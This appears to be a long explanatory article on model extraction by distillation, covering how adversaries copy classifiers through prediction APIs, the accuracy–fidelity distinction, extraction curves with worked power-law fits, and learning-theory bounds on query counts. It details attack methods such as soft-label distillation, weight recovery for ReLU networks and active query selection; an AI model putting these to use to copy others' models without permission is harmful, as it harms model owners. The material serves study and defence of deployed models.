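# Model extraction by distillation: how a copy's accuracy grows with the number of queries

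## What model extraction by distillation is

In model extraction, someone who can use a trained machine-learning model but cannot look inside it makes a copy. The copier sends inputs to the model, records the answers, and trains a second model to give the same ones. This training technique is called distillation, and developers also use it to compress their own models. The copier never obtains the owner's model file. Taking that file is a different offence, which *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) classes as direct model theft.

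### The setting

Most of the vocabulary comes from work on classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, for example 0.7 for sparrow, 0.2 for finch and 0.1 for wren. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

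*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) describes the attack as a game between two players. One has trained a network, the victim, and deployed it behind an interface that accepts images and returns probabilities. The other, the adversary, does not know the victim's architecture, its training data, or even what the classes stand for, since the victim returns only a list of K numbers without class names. The adversary has their own images, which may come from a very different source than the victim's training data. Each image sent to the victim, with the answer it returns, is one query. Queries take time or money, so the adversary can make at most B of them, the query budget. The queried images, paired with the victim's answers, form the transfer set. The adversary then picks an architecture and trains a network, called the copy, on the transfer set. In *Knockoff Nets* the copy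 begins as a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, so it does not have to learn basic visual features from the queries.

Versions of this threat model differ most in what the victim returns. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five possibilities: the most likely class alone, that class with its probability, the top few classes with their probabilities, the probabilities of all classes, and the raw logits. An answer with only the most likely class is called a hard label, and one with a probability for every class is called a soft label.

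Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a hard label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or about ten bits for a classifier with a thousand classes. They add that this limits what one answer can convey but does not determine how many answers an attack needs. Commercial services already offered soft labels when the field began. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that the prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values along with the class.

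### The distillation loss and temperature

Training needs a number that measures how far the copy's answer lies from the victim's. The usual choice is the cross-entropy. If the victim gives class k the probability pₖ and the copy gives it qₖ, the loss on that input is

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

and training adjusts the copy's weights to lower the average of H over the transfer set.

For the bird photograph, the victim returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a half-trained copy returns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is −(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 0.89. If the victim had returned only "sparrow", the target would be 1, 0, 0 and the loss would be −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

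The two losses have different minimums, so the smaller figure does not mean a better fit. The soft-label loss is lowest when the copy's probabilities equal the victim's, where it is about 0.80, the entropy of the victim's answer. Training can remove only the remaining 0.09, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answers. The hard-label loss can fall to zero, but only if the copy gives sparrow a probability of 1, whereas the victim gave it 0.7. Gradient descent pushes each of the copy's logits in proportion to pₖ − qₖ. This difference is +0.2 for sparrow and −0.1 for each of the others with the soft label, and +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 with the hard label. Training on the hard label therefore pushes the copy's probability for sparrow past 0.7, and the label does not show that the victim gave finch a higher probability than wren.

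Those second and third choices are very useful because the ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers show how the network generalises. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW, which a good network will very rarely mistake for a garbage truck, but will still mistake for a garbage truck far more often than for a carrot. However, a confident network gives wrong answers such tiny probabilities that they barely affect the cross-entropy. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another 2 gets the reverse.

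Hinton's team fixed this with a temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. Raising T above 1 draws the probabilities closer together, while T = 1 leaves them unchanged. The copy trains at the same temperature as its targets and returns to T = 1 afterwards. An adversary who sees probabilities but no logits can get the same effect, as Jagielski and colleagues do, by raising each returned probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. With T = 2, the bird answer becomes roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. With T = 20, the ratio between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ shrinks from a thousand to about 1.4, and the two values become about 0.50 and 0.35 relative to the leading class, which is large enough to affect training. This works only if the service returns the small probabilities rather than rounding them to zero.

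Hinton's team measured the gain on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. In a second trial, the team removed every 3 from the transfer set. The small network still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly, and 98.6% of them after the team corrected a single parameter that made it predict 3 too rarely. The correction used the test set, so an adversary could not count on it. Even without it, the soft labels on other digits had conveyed most of what a 3 looks like. An adversary whose images cover the victim's classes badly relies on the same effect.

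### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

A copy is commonly judged by its accuracy or its fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the true class. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same class as the victim, right or wrong. If the victim gets eight of ten test inputs right, a copy that agrees with it on all ten has 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy.

| Network | Wrong on inputs | Accuracy | Fidelity |
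|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 9 and 10 | 80% | – |
| Copy A | 9 and 10, with the victim's wrong answers | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | none | 100% | 80% |
| Copy C | 1 and 2 | 80% | 60% |

Copy B is the best bird classifier but a worse replica than A. Tramèr and colleagues note in a footnote that a copy can predict the true labels better than its victim and still match the victim poorly. Copy C has exactly the victim's accuracy, so anyone who reported only that figure would suppose the copying had gone perfectly. If the victim has accuracy a and the copy has accuracy b on the same inputs, fidelity lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. For a victim at 95% and a copy at 94%, that range is 89% to 99%. Accuracy and fidelity can differ widely only where the networks make many errors.

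Fidelity also depends on which inputs are used to test the copy, so a fidelity figure is incomplete without its test distribution. Tramèr's team tested their copies on held-out data resembling the victim's training examples and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. One copy of a small neural network, made with 1,112 queries, agreed with its victim on 98.17% of the held-out data and 94.32% of the uniform inputs.

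Functionally equivalent extraction is a far stricter goal. It requires the copy to give the same output as the victim on every input, including inputs no user would send. Training on examples does not usually achieve this, so researchers who want equivalence tend to recover the weights directly. The classic target is a network built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The output of such a network is piecewise linear. Along a straight line through the input space, it bends wherever a unit switches on or off. Researchers can use the change of slope at the bend to calculate the weights feeding that unit, up to a scale and a sign that they determine with further queries and algebra. Jagielski and colleagues did this on digit classifiers with one hidden layer. Their copies of networks with 12,500 to 50,000 parameters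 agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images, and their copies of networks with 100,000 parameters agreed on 99.98% of them.

This required about twelve queries per parameter, some 150,000 for the smallest network, and access to logits in double precision. The same team used about as many queries to distill an image classifier with 193 million parameters, but got only an approximate copy. Later, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered deep ReLU networks without knowing the number of layers or their widths in advance, though they still needed raw numerical outputs. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge exact recovery impractical for networks of commercial size because it takes too many queries and too much computation.

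Even a functionally equivalent copy may not have the victim's weights. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU, along with its bias, and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so no set of answers could distinguish the two versions. High agreement doesn't show that the weights are close, either. In 40 runs on small synthetic networks, Biswas and colleagues built copies that agreed with their victims on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 fresh inputs, using privileged access to the victims' internals at several stages. When they withheld the victim's weights from the step that determines signs, they got more of the signs wrong, but final agreement stayed high.

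### Why people extract models, and how ordinary distillation differs

Jagielski's team divide adversaries into two kinds, which explains why accuracy and fidelity are both still used as measures. Some adversaries want to use the service without paying for it, or to sell a rival, so they want accuracy and would choose Copy B over Copy A. Others want to study the victim before attacking it in another way. They want fidelity because they hope to exploit the victim's mistakes. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, call the two motives theft and reconnaissance.

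Tramèr's team give an example of extraction used for reconnaissance. An existing attack could reconstruct a recognisable face from a face-recognition model's training data with about 20,600 queries per person, or some 800,000 for all 40 people in the set. The team instead used 41,216 queries to extract the model, then ran the reconstruction on their copy, which required no further queries to the original. They recovered all 40 faces with about a twentieth of the queries. Extraction for theft is profitable whenever the queries and training cost less than the fees the adversary would otherwise owe.

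An owner who distils their own model runs much the same training step with more information. The owner has the logits, can set any temperature, and has the original training data with its true labels. Owners commonly train on a weighted sum of two losses, one against the soft labels and one against the true labels. Orekondy's adversary has no logits or true labels, and draws images from a distribution unrelated to the victim's. An owner usually wants a smaller network that takes less compute to run, whereas an adversary may choose a copy of any size. Distillation is an attack when it is done without the owner's permission, regardless of the loss function.

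### Early history

Shen and colleagues trace the question of recovering a network from its answers back to work by Baum in 1991. Distillation was developed separately, to save computation. Rich Caruana and collaborators had shown that one small model could learn what a large ensemble of models had learned, and in 2015 Hinton's team generalised the method with temperature and named it distillation. Ensembles were too slow to serve to many users, so the team wanted a single network that did nearly as well.

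Within a year the same procedure appeared as an attack. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a copy from hard labels alone. They started with a handful of images and generated more queries by shifting those images in the directions that changed the copy's output fastest. They wanted the copy's decision boundaries, where its answer changes from one class to another, to lie near the victim's, so that adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) would work on both. They said they were not aiming for accuracy. A network they had trained through the online service MetaMind, without access to its internals, misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on the copy.

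Later in 2016, Tramèr's team studied attacks on services that sell predictions. Their simplest attack involves no learning. A logistic regression model with d input features returns p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), so ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, and each answer gives a linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns w and β. With d + 1 suitable queries, the adversary can solve for the model exactly. On the team's test problems, this took 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost under ten cents at Google's prices. The equations for neural networks can't be solved this directly, so the team minimised a loss over the collected answers, which is essentially distillation.

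*Knockoff Nets* (2019) dropped the assumption that the adversary holds data like the victim's and tested large image classifiers by querying them with unrelated photographs. Jagielski's team then distinguished accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence. Few researchers reported both accuracy and fidelity at the time. The team recovered weights over two thousand times more precisely than an earlier attack that had read them from a chip's physical emissions, but it could not compare the fidelity of the two copies because the earlier paper gave only accuracy. Researchers have since applied the distinction between accuracy and fidelity to language models, where two answers can agree but use different words. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) scores a copy both by its share of correct answers on six tasks and by how closely the text of 3,000 of its responses resembles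 the victim's.

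## How accuracy is measured against the number of queries

To measure how accuracy or fidelity changes with more queries, researchers train a series of copies, each on a different number of queries, and plot each copy's score against that number. This plot is called an extraction curve. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on services that explain their predictions, recommends extraction curves because a final score alone may not show whether a technique saves ten queries or millions. It also recommends comparing attacks by how many queries each needs to reach the same fidelity.

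### Running the measurement

The experimenter varies the number of queries and keeps the rest of the attack fixed, including the victim, the form of its answers, the source of the inputs, the rule for choosing among them, and the copy's architecture and starting weights. If any of these changed too, nobody could tell which change had affected the copy's accuracy. Training settings such as the learning rate are an exception, because values that suit 1,000 examples may not suit 50,000. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how error falls as training data grows, reports that the regular curves found in deep networks appear only after significant tuning at each data size. So it makes sense to keep the tuning procedure fixed and let it pick new settings for each number of queries.

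Query budgets should rise by a roughly constant factor, as in 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 queries, because copies usually improve fastest at small budgets. Evenly spaced budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 would miss most of the improvement in accuracy. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100% of a full query allowance to test twelve attacks on graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items.

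Each query budget needs a new copy, trained from the same starting point. Training the 1,000-query copy further on more queries would mix the effect of more data with that of longer training. If the attack chooses its queries as it goes, the whole attack has to run again for each budget. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tests an attack of this kind, which selects images near the copy's decision boundaries over a set number of rounds. Because the number of images selected per round depends on the total budget, the first 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query attack differ from those of a 1,000-query attack, so stopping the larger attack early gives the wrong accuracy for 1,000 queries.

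Two copies made with the same number of queries differ because chance affects the starting weights, the order of training and the choice of queries. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) models the variance of a test score after training on n examples as σ₀² + σ̂²/n. The σ₀² term comes from initialisation and optimisation and stays constant as n grows, while the σ̂²/n term comes from the choice of examples and shrinks. Experimenters estimate this spread by training several copies at each query budget with different random seeds.

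Some attacks' results vary so much between runs that a few seeds are not enough for a reliable average. Zhao and colleagues tested one attack on a graph of computer products that customers bought together. Its fidelity averaged 67.0% at the full budget, with a standard deviation of 44.8 points over three seeds. Runs of 93%, 93% and 15% would give about those figures. Another attack's average fell from 41.5% to 27.7% when the budget doubled, but its standard deviation was about 15 points at both budgets, so the drop may be noise.

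The test inputs must be new to the copy, which could otherwise score well by memorising answers. They should also be new to the victim, which makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data. *GraphIP-Bench* splits every dataset into four non-overlapping parts, for training the victim, tuning, querying and testing. The size of the test set limits precision. With 10,000 test inputs, a score near 93% has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, which matters when looking for gains of one point.

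### Reference lines

An extraction curve is hard to interpret without three reference lines. The lowest is chance, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. On an unbalanced task, a copy that always returns the most common class can score much higher without having learned anything about individual inputs, so its score is the better baseline.

The second line is the victim's own accuracy. Comparing the copy's accuracy with it shows how much of the victim's performance the copy has reproduced, though a copy can exceed it. One of Oliynyk's victims classified 93.61% of test images correctly, and a copy trained on 45,000 of its answers classified 96.67% correctly. The copy started from weights trained on ImageNet, whereas the victim was trained from scratch.

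The third line shows what the victim contributed. It plots the accuracy of a model that has the same architecture, starting weights and inputs as the copy, but is trained on true labels the adversary could have obtained elsewhere instead of the victim's outputs. If this model's curve matches the copy's, the victim has only saved the adversary the work of labelling. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, conclude that this is largely the case when the adversary has inputs from the victim's own data distribution.

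They give prices for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Human labels for the whole set cost about $2,400, or 4 cents an image. An adversary who needs only 3,000 queries could pay up to 80 cents for each without spending more than the owner did on labels. But the adversary could instead have people label those 3,000 images for $120, so the victim's answers are worth more than 4 cents each only if they improve the copy more than human labels do.

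The no-victim line is useful on a fidelity plot as well, since two models that learn the same task agree on many inputs anyway. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) makes this comparison for networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions. In all 30 pairings of a large network with a small one, distillation brought the small network's probabilities closer to the large one's than training without a teacher, and on average it more than halved the divergence. But a network of only a thousand parameters ended up as far from its teacher with distillation as without it.

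### The fitted curve

Researchers often summarise a learning curve with a power law plus a constant. For extraction, the natural quantity to fit is the disagreement d, which is one minus the fidelity:

d(B) = d∞ + c B^(−α)

Here d∞ is the floor, the disagreement that would remain however many queries the adversary made with this setup, so fidelity cannot exceed 1 − d∞. The second term is the excess disagreement, which further queries can remove. With B counted in thousands, c is the excess at 1,000 queries. The exponent α sets how fast the excess shrinks, since each doubling of B multiplies it by 2^(−α). Halving the excess takes four times as many queries with α = 0.5, a common value in learning theory, and 32 times as many with α = 0.2.

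If the floor is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A positive floor makes the line bend and level off. The local exponent, which is the slope between two neighbouring budgets with its sign reversed, shows where this happens:

α_local = ln(d₁/d₂) / ln(B₂/B₁)

A steady fall in the local exponent is a sign of a floor, though noise can produce one too.

Hoiem and colleagues checked this form on 16 image classifiers by leaving out one training-set size at a time and predicting the error at that size from the errors at the others. The form predicted these errors more accurately than the alternatives they tried, including one with the exponent fixed at 0.5.

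The formula does not cover every query budget. According to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), models trained on very small datasets do little better than guessing, and the power law begins only with more data, so the fit should exclude points close to chance. The formula also cannot describe accuracy that falls as queries increase. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* trains a new copy of a language model at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and some copies trained on more queries did worse than those trained on fewer.

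Saturation needs a definition that does not depend on the fit. A simple one uses the gain per doubling:

g = (F₂ − F₁) / log₂(B₂/B₁)

where F₁ and F₂ are the fidelities at two neighbouring budgets. The experimenter picks a threshold in advance, say one percentage point, and calls the curve saturated from the budget at which g drops below it and stays there. The threshold should be larger than the noise between seeds.

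Zhao and colleagues use another measure, the number of queries at which an attack first reaches 90% of its own best fidelity. This is easy to compute, but it makes a weak attack look efficient if the attack quickly reaches a low maximum. An attack can also pass the 90% mark while its fidelity is still rising steeply.

### A worked fit

Oliynyk and colleagues give enough figures to try this out. They trained three victims on CIFAR-10: a SimpleNet with about 5 million parameters and two ResNet-34s with about 21 million each. One ResNet-34 was trained from scratch and the other started from ImageNet weights. Each copy had its victim's architecture and learned from hard labels on original data. The SimpleNet copies started from scratch and the ResNet copies from ImageNet weights. The table gives their fidelity on 10,000 test images, with the gain per doubling since the previous budget in brackets.

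| Queries | SimpleNet | ResNet-34, victim from scratch | ResNet-34, victim pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.39% | 78.74% | 81.79% |
| 5,000 | 73.01% (9.7) | 87.24% (3.7) | 90.91% (3.9) |
| 10,000 | 79.93% (6.9) | 90.51% (3.3) | 92.73% (1.8) |
| 20,000 | 86.33% (6.4) | 92.39% (1.9) | 95.16% (2.4) |
| 45,000 | 90.61% (3.7) | 93.50% (0.9) | 96.84% (1.4) |

The gains per doubling and all the fits below are new calculations from the paper's published fidelities. Each fit is a least-squares line of log(disagreement − floor) against log(budget), where the floor is an assumed value. The exponent is the line's slope with the sign reversed.

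For SimpleNet, the disagreement falls from 49.61% to 9.39%. A power law with no floor has an exponent of 0.44, so each doubling of the queries removes about a quarter of the remaining disagreement. The local exponents are 0.38, 0.43, 0.55 and 0.46, with no sign of levelling off. Assuming a floor of 3 percentage points worsens the fit, increasing its largest error from 2.4 points to 4.3. If SimpleNet has a ceiling, it lies beyond the range of these query budgets.

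For copies of the ResNet-34 that was trained from scratch, the local exponents are 0.32, 0.43, 0.32 and 0.19, so the curve flattens at the end. It just meets the one-point threshold for saturation between 20,000 and 45,000 queries, but a half-point threshold would put saturation at a higher number of queries. The curve for copies of the pre-trained ResNet-34 does not flatten, with an exponent of 0.45 overall and 0.53 over the last interval.

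It would be natural to read a ceiling off the flattening curve, but five points hardly constrain one:

| Assumed floor | Ceiling on fidelity | Fitted exponent | Largest miss | Next doubling gains under 1 point from | Predicted fidelity at 450,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100% | 0.32 | 0.5 points | 85,000 queries | 97.1% |
| 3 points | 97% | 0.45 | 0.7 points | 36,000 queries | 95.8% |
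| 4 points | 96% | 0.52 | 0.9 points | 26,000 queries | 95.2% |
| 5 points | 95% | 0.64 | 2.0 points | 19,000 queries | 94.6% |

The first three fits all pass within a point of every measurement, but their exponents range from 0.32 to 0.52. A larger exponent with a higher floor gives much the same curve as a smaller exponent with a lower floor, so an exponent quoted without its floor means little.

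The fit with a 5-point floor looks worse, mostly at 1,000 queries, but this depends on how the fit weights its errors. Minimising errors in percentage points instead of logarithms halves its largest miss to about 1.0 percentage points and lowers its exponent to 0.55. The paper gives one figure per query budget without error bars, so we can't use the spread between seeds to choose the weighting.

Hoiem and colleagues tested for the same weakness and found it. They fitted a curve to four points 100 times, redrawing the points each time from the measured mean and spread. The predicted error floor varied widely, but the error at the largest of the four sizes and the slope there stayed stable, so they prefer to report those two quantities.

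They call their measure of slope data-reliance. In the notation used here, it is 2α times the excess disagreement at the largest budget, and quadrupling the budget would reduce disagreement by roughly half that amount. Data-reliance at 45,000 queries is about 8.6 points for SimpleNet. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, it is 4.0 with no floor and 2.6 with a 4-point floor. Quadrupling the budget would therefore bring the SimpleNet copy about four points closer to its victim, and the ResNet copy only one or two. This comparison holds even though the ceiling is unknown, but it cannot separate the effects of the architecture, the victim and the ImageNet weights, because all three changed between the two curves.

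Whether the curve appears to saturate also depends on which score is plotted. Over the last interval, fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch rose by 1.1 points, while the copy's accuracy rose from 94.73% to 96.67%. Accuracy, the score that would concern an owner who fears a rival product, was therefore not saturating. The copy's error rate fell with a local exponent of 0.57, about three times the exponent for disagreement. The copy was already more accurate than its victim, but its answers had almost stopped getting closer to the victim's.

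### What the adversary sees

All of these scores come from the CIFAR-10 test set, which a real adversary may not have. An adversary can hold back some of their own images as a validation set, but these resemble the transfer set and may not resemble the inputs the victim was built for. Oliynyk and colleagues measured the resulting error by scoring ResNet-18 copies both ways. They used two sources of images: CINIC-10, a harder dataset with the same ten classes, and pictures from an image generator prompted with class names. These are the scores for copies of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch:

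| Images | Queries | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Validation fidelity | Test fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 64.30% | 71.32% | 67.70% | 71.49% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 71.02% | 89.43% | 77.88% | 89.64% |
| Generated | 1,000 | 94.58% | 66.06% | 91.22% | 66.32% |
| Generated | 45,000 | 95.08% | 77.10% | 92.94% | 77.28% |

With generated images, the adversary would greatly overestimate the copy's accuracy. Across all three victims and all five budgets, validation accuracy was above 93% while test accuracy was between 66% and 79%. The generated images were easier to classify than real photographs, and the validation set was as easy as the transfer set. With CINIC-10, the adversary would underestimate the copy's accuracy. At 45,000 queries, the copy was 18 points more accurate on the victim's task than on the adversary's validation images.

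The validation scores also give the wrong shape for the curve. With generated images, validation fidelity rose by only 1.7 points between 1,000 and 45,000 queries, while test fidelity rose by 11. An adversary watching the validation score would conclude that the copy had saturated at 1,000 queries, and might stop. The two scores can even move in opposite directions. For copies of the pre-trained ResNet-34, validation accuracy rose from 96.92% at 5,000 queries to 97.58% at 20,000, while test accuracy fell from 71.97% to 69.01%, though the fall may be noise.

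A small set of labelled original data would correct most of this, if the adversary could get one. The owner already has such data and can measure how good a copy is even when the adversary cannot. Owners assessing how exposed their model is should therefore use their own test set and not assume that adversaries will recognise the best point to stop.

### Recommended practice, and queries needed versus budget allowed

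Few published experiments produce curves that can be compared with one another. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Some did not report accuracy, and some did not report fidelity. Only 7 stated whether the victim had started from pre-trained weights, and only 18 stated this for the copy. The review sorted the papers into 24 categories by what the adversary knew, and no category held more than 11 papers.

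The reviewers recommend that, before the experiment, researchers state what data the adversary has, what the victim returns, whether the adversary knows the victim's architecture, which networks were pre-trained and on what, and how large the budget is. Researchers should check the adversary's images for accidental overlap with the victim's training and test data. They should compare their attack with earlier ones that assume the same knowledge, using either the same victim or one trained to about the same accuracy. They should report fidelity, accuracy and the victim's accuracy together, and leave a dataset's standard test set intact. They should also run the attack without each added component to show that the component helps. The reviewers also ask for public code and negative results.

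If the victim labels the adversary's validation set, the query budget should ideally include those labels. Leaving them out can change a curve considerably. The budgets in the worked fit exclude 5,000 validation images used for tuning. If the adversary had to send those images to the victim, the smallest budget would be 6,000 queries instead of 1,000, and the largest 50,000 instead of 45,000. The proportional error is largest for the smallest budgets, which make extraction appear to need the fewest queries. Refitting SimpleNet's curve with the corrected budgets raises its exponent from 0.44 to 0.77, although the copies' accuracies are the same.

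*SoK* also points out that one request for an explanation may make the service run its model many times, so a paper should specify whether its query count refers to requests or model runs.

Oliynyk and colleagues also separate two quantities that papers often treat as one. The number of queries needed is a property of the attack, such as the point where the copy stops improving. The query budget is an outside limit, set by the service's rules, the adversary's money or a monitor that cuts off suspicious users. A paper that reports "50,000 queries" may mean either. If 50,000 was just the size of the dataset, only a curve of accuracy against queries can show whether the copy would have done as well with 20,000 or was still improving when the images ran out.

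The part of the curve that matters for a deployed model depends on how many queries an attacker can make. Most experiments in the 47 papers used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries. The reviewers cite a survey of AI systems in use, in which outsiders could not query most of the systems at all. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, while some systems allowed fewer than 1,000 queries or even fewer than 100. At 1,000 queries, the SimpleNet copy agreed with its victim on half the test images and the ResNet-34 copies on about 80%, so a limit that would protect one model could leave another badly exposed.

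## What learning theory says about the number of queries

Extraction by distillation is supervised learning in which the victim supplies the labels, so learning theory applies to it. In that theory, a model's error is the share of inputs it labels wrongly, which here means differently from the victim.

### The basic guarantee

The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The adversary draws B inputs at random from some distribution and chooses a copy from a fixed set of candidates, the model class, such as every setting of one architecture's weights. "Approximately correct" means that the copy disagrees with the victim on at most a share ε of new inputs from the same distribution. "Probably" means that the probability of this is at least 1 − δ, since any learning method can fail on an unlucky draw of queries.

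Suppose the class contains M models, including the victim, and the adversary picks any model that matches all B answers. A model that disagrees with the victim on more than a share ε of inputs matches one random answer with probability below 1 − ε, and all B of them with probability below (1 − ε)^B, which is at most e^(−εB). There are fewer than M such models, so the chance that any of them survives is below M e^(−εB). Setting this equal to δ gives a sufficient number of queries:

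B = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million candidates, a target disagreement of 1% and 95% confidence, the number of queries is (13.8 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 1,700. Halving the target disagreement doubles this number. Increasing the number of candidates to a trillion, with the target still at 1%, raises it only to about 3,100.

If the class does not contain the victim, there may be no candidate that matches every answer, so one mismatch no longer rules a model out. The adversary has to distinguish a model that disagrees with the victim on 5% of inputs from one that disagrees on 6%. This is like comparing two candidates in an opinion poll, where the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, gives

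B = 2 ln(2M/δ) / ε²

for a copy whose disagreement is within ε of the best candidate's. With the same million models and the same tolerances, this is about 350,000 queries, some 200 times as many. The best candidate's own disagreement is a floor that no budget removes.

A requirement of 1/ε queries corresponds to an exponent α of 1 in the fitted curve, and 1/ε² corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 for the excess above the floor. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) quotes a bound that covers both cases, about V(ν + ε)/ε² queries up to logarithmic factors, where ν is the floor and V is the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It replaces ln M when the class is infinite, and for a linear classifier it is roughly the number of weights. The bound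 is close to V/ε when ε is much larger than ν, and close to Vν/ε² when ε is much smaller. A copy that cannot fully match its victim may therefore improve with an exponent near 1 at first and slow to 0.5 as it approaches the floor.

*MISLEADER* (2025), which proposes a defence built from several distilled models, derives the square-root rate directly for extraction. Its bound on the gap between a copy's average loss on the transfer set and its loss on new inputs shrinks as 1/√B.

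For deep networks, the finite-class bound is far larger than the number of queries needed in practice. A SimpleNet with 5 million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^160,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 111 million, and the bound for 10% disagreement is 1.1 billion queries. The SimpleNet copy in the worked fit reached that level with 45,000. The bound is valid but loose because it covers every possible setting of the weights, including those that training would never reach. It is more useful for predicting how the number of queries grows than the number itself.

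### How the rate depends on the form of the answers

In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2023) worked out how much faster a copy learns when the victim's answers contain probabilities. They assume a finite list of S inputs and A labels, where the answer for one input gives no information about another. They measure error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the victim's probabilities and the copy's.

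With S possible inputs, A labels and B queries, the copy's error falls as √(SA/B) if each answer is one label drawn at random from the victim's probabilities, much as a language model samples a word. If each answer gives all the probabilities, the error falls as S/B. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 with 100 inputs and ten labels takes about 100,000 queries in the first case and 1,000 in the second. A classifier that always returns its top class is a different case, because repeating a query reveals nothing new.

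A service may also return a sampled label and its probability. Zhao and Zhu prove that the error can then fall as SA/B. The most obvious loss, which weights each label's cross-entropy by its returned probability, doesn't achieve this because it counts every probability twice, once in how often the label appears and once in its weight. The copy converges to the squares of the victim's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. For the bird photograph, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, however many queries the adversary made. A squared-error loss on the logits removes this bias.

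### What choosing the queries can save

Random queries become wasteful as the copy improves, because the adversary can already predict most of the answers. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the victim model outputs 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. After 1,000 random queries, the nearest queried points on either side of the threshold are each about 0.001 away, so the copy's threshold is off by roughly that much. The next random query has about a 1 in 500 chance of landing between those two points, the only place where the adversary can't already predict the answer.

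Binary search always queries the middle of the remaining interval, so each answer halves it. Ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original length. For an error of one in a million, random querying needs about a million queries and binary search needs 20.

In active learning, the learner chooses the inputs it learns from. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that any active learning algorithm that can invent its own inputs can also be used as an extraction attack, with the same number of queries. For linear classifiers, under suitable input distributions, active learning reduces the number of queries needed from about V/ε to about V log(1/ε). On a linear classifier of 64-pixel digit images, their attack needed 900 queries (nine cents at Amazon's price) to bring the copy's weights within 10⁻⁴ of the victim's, after both were scaled to length one.

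A small change to the victim can eliminate the saving. Suppose the victim answers 1 only inside an interval of width 0.001 and 0 everywhere else. Binary search cannot locate the interval's endpoints until a query lands inside it, which takes on the order of 1,000 queries whether the adversary picks points at random or along a grid.

The disagreement coefficient θ measures this difference. For a given r, consider all models that disagree with the victim on at most a share r of inputs. θ compares r with the share of inputs on which at least one of these models disagrees with the victim, and is the largest ratio of that share to r, for any r down to the target error ε. For thresholds, all the disagreements lie within r of the victim's threshold, so θ is 2. A narrow interval could be anywhere on the line, so θ is on the order of 1/ε. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*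 (Gaikwad, 2026) gives the number of actively chosen queries needed as about Vθ log(1/ε), so when θ reaches 1/ε, choosing queries actively no longer reduces the number needed.

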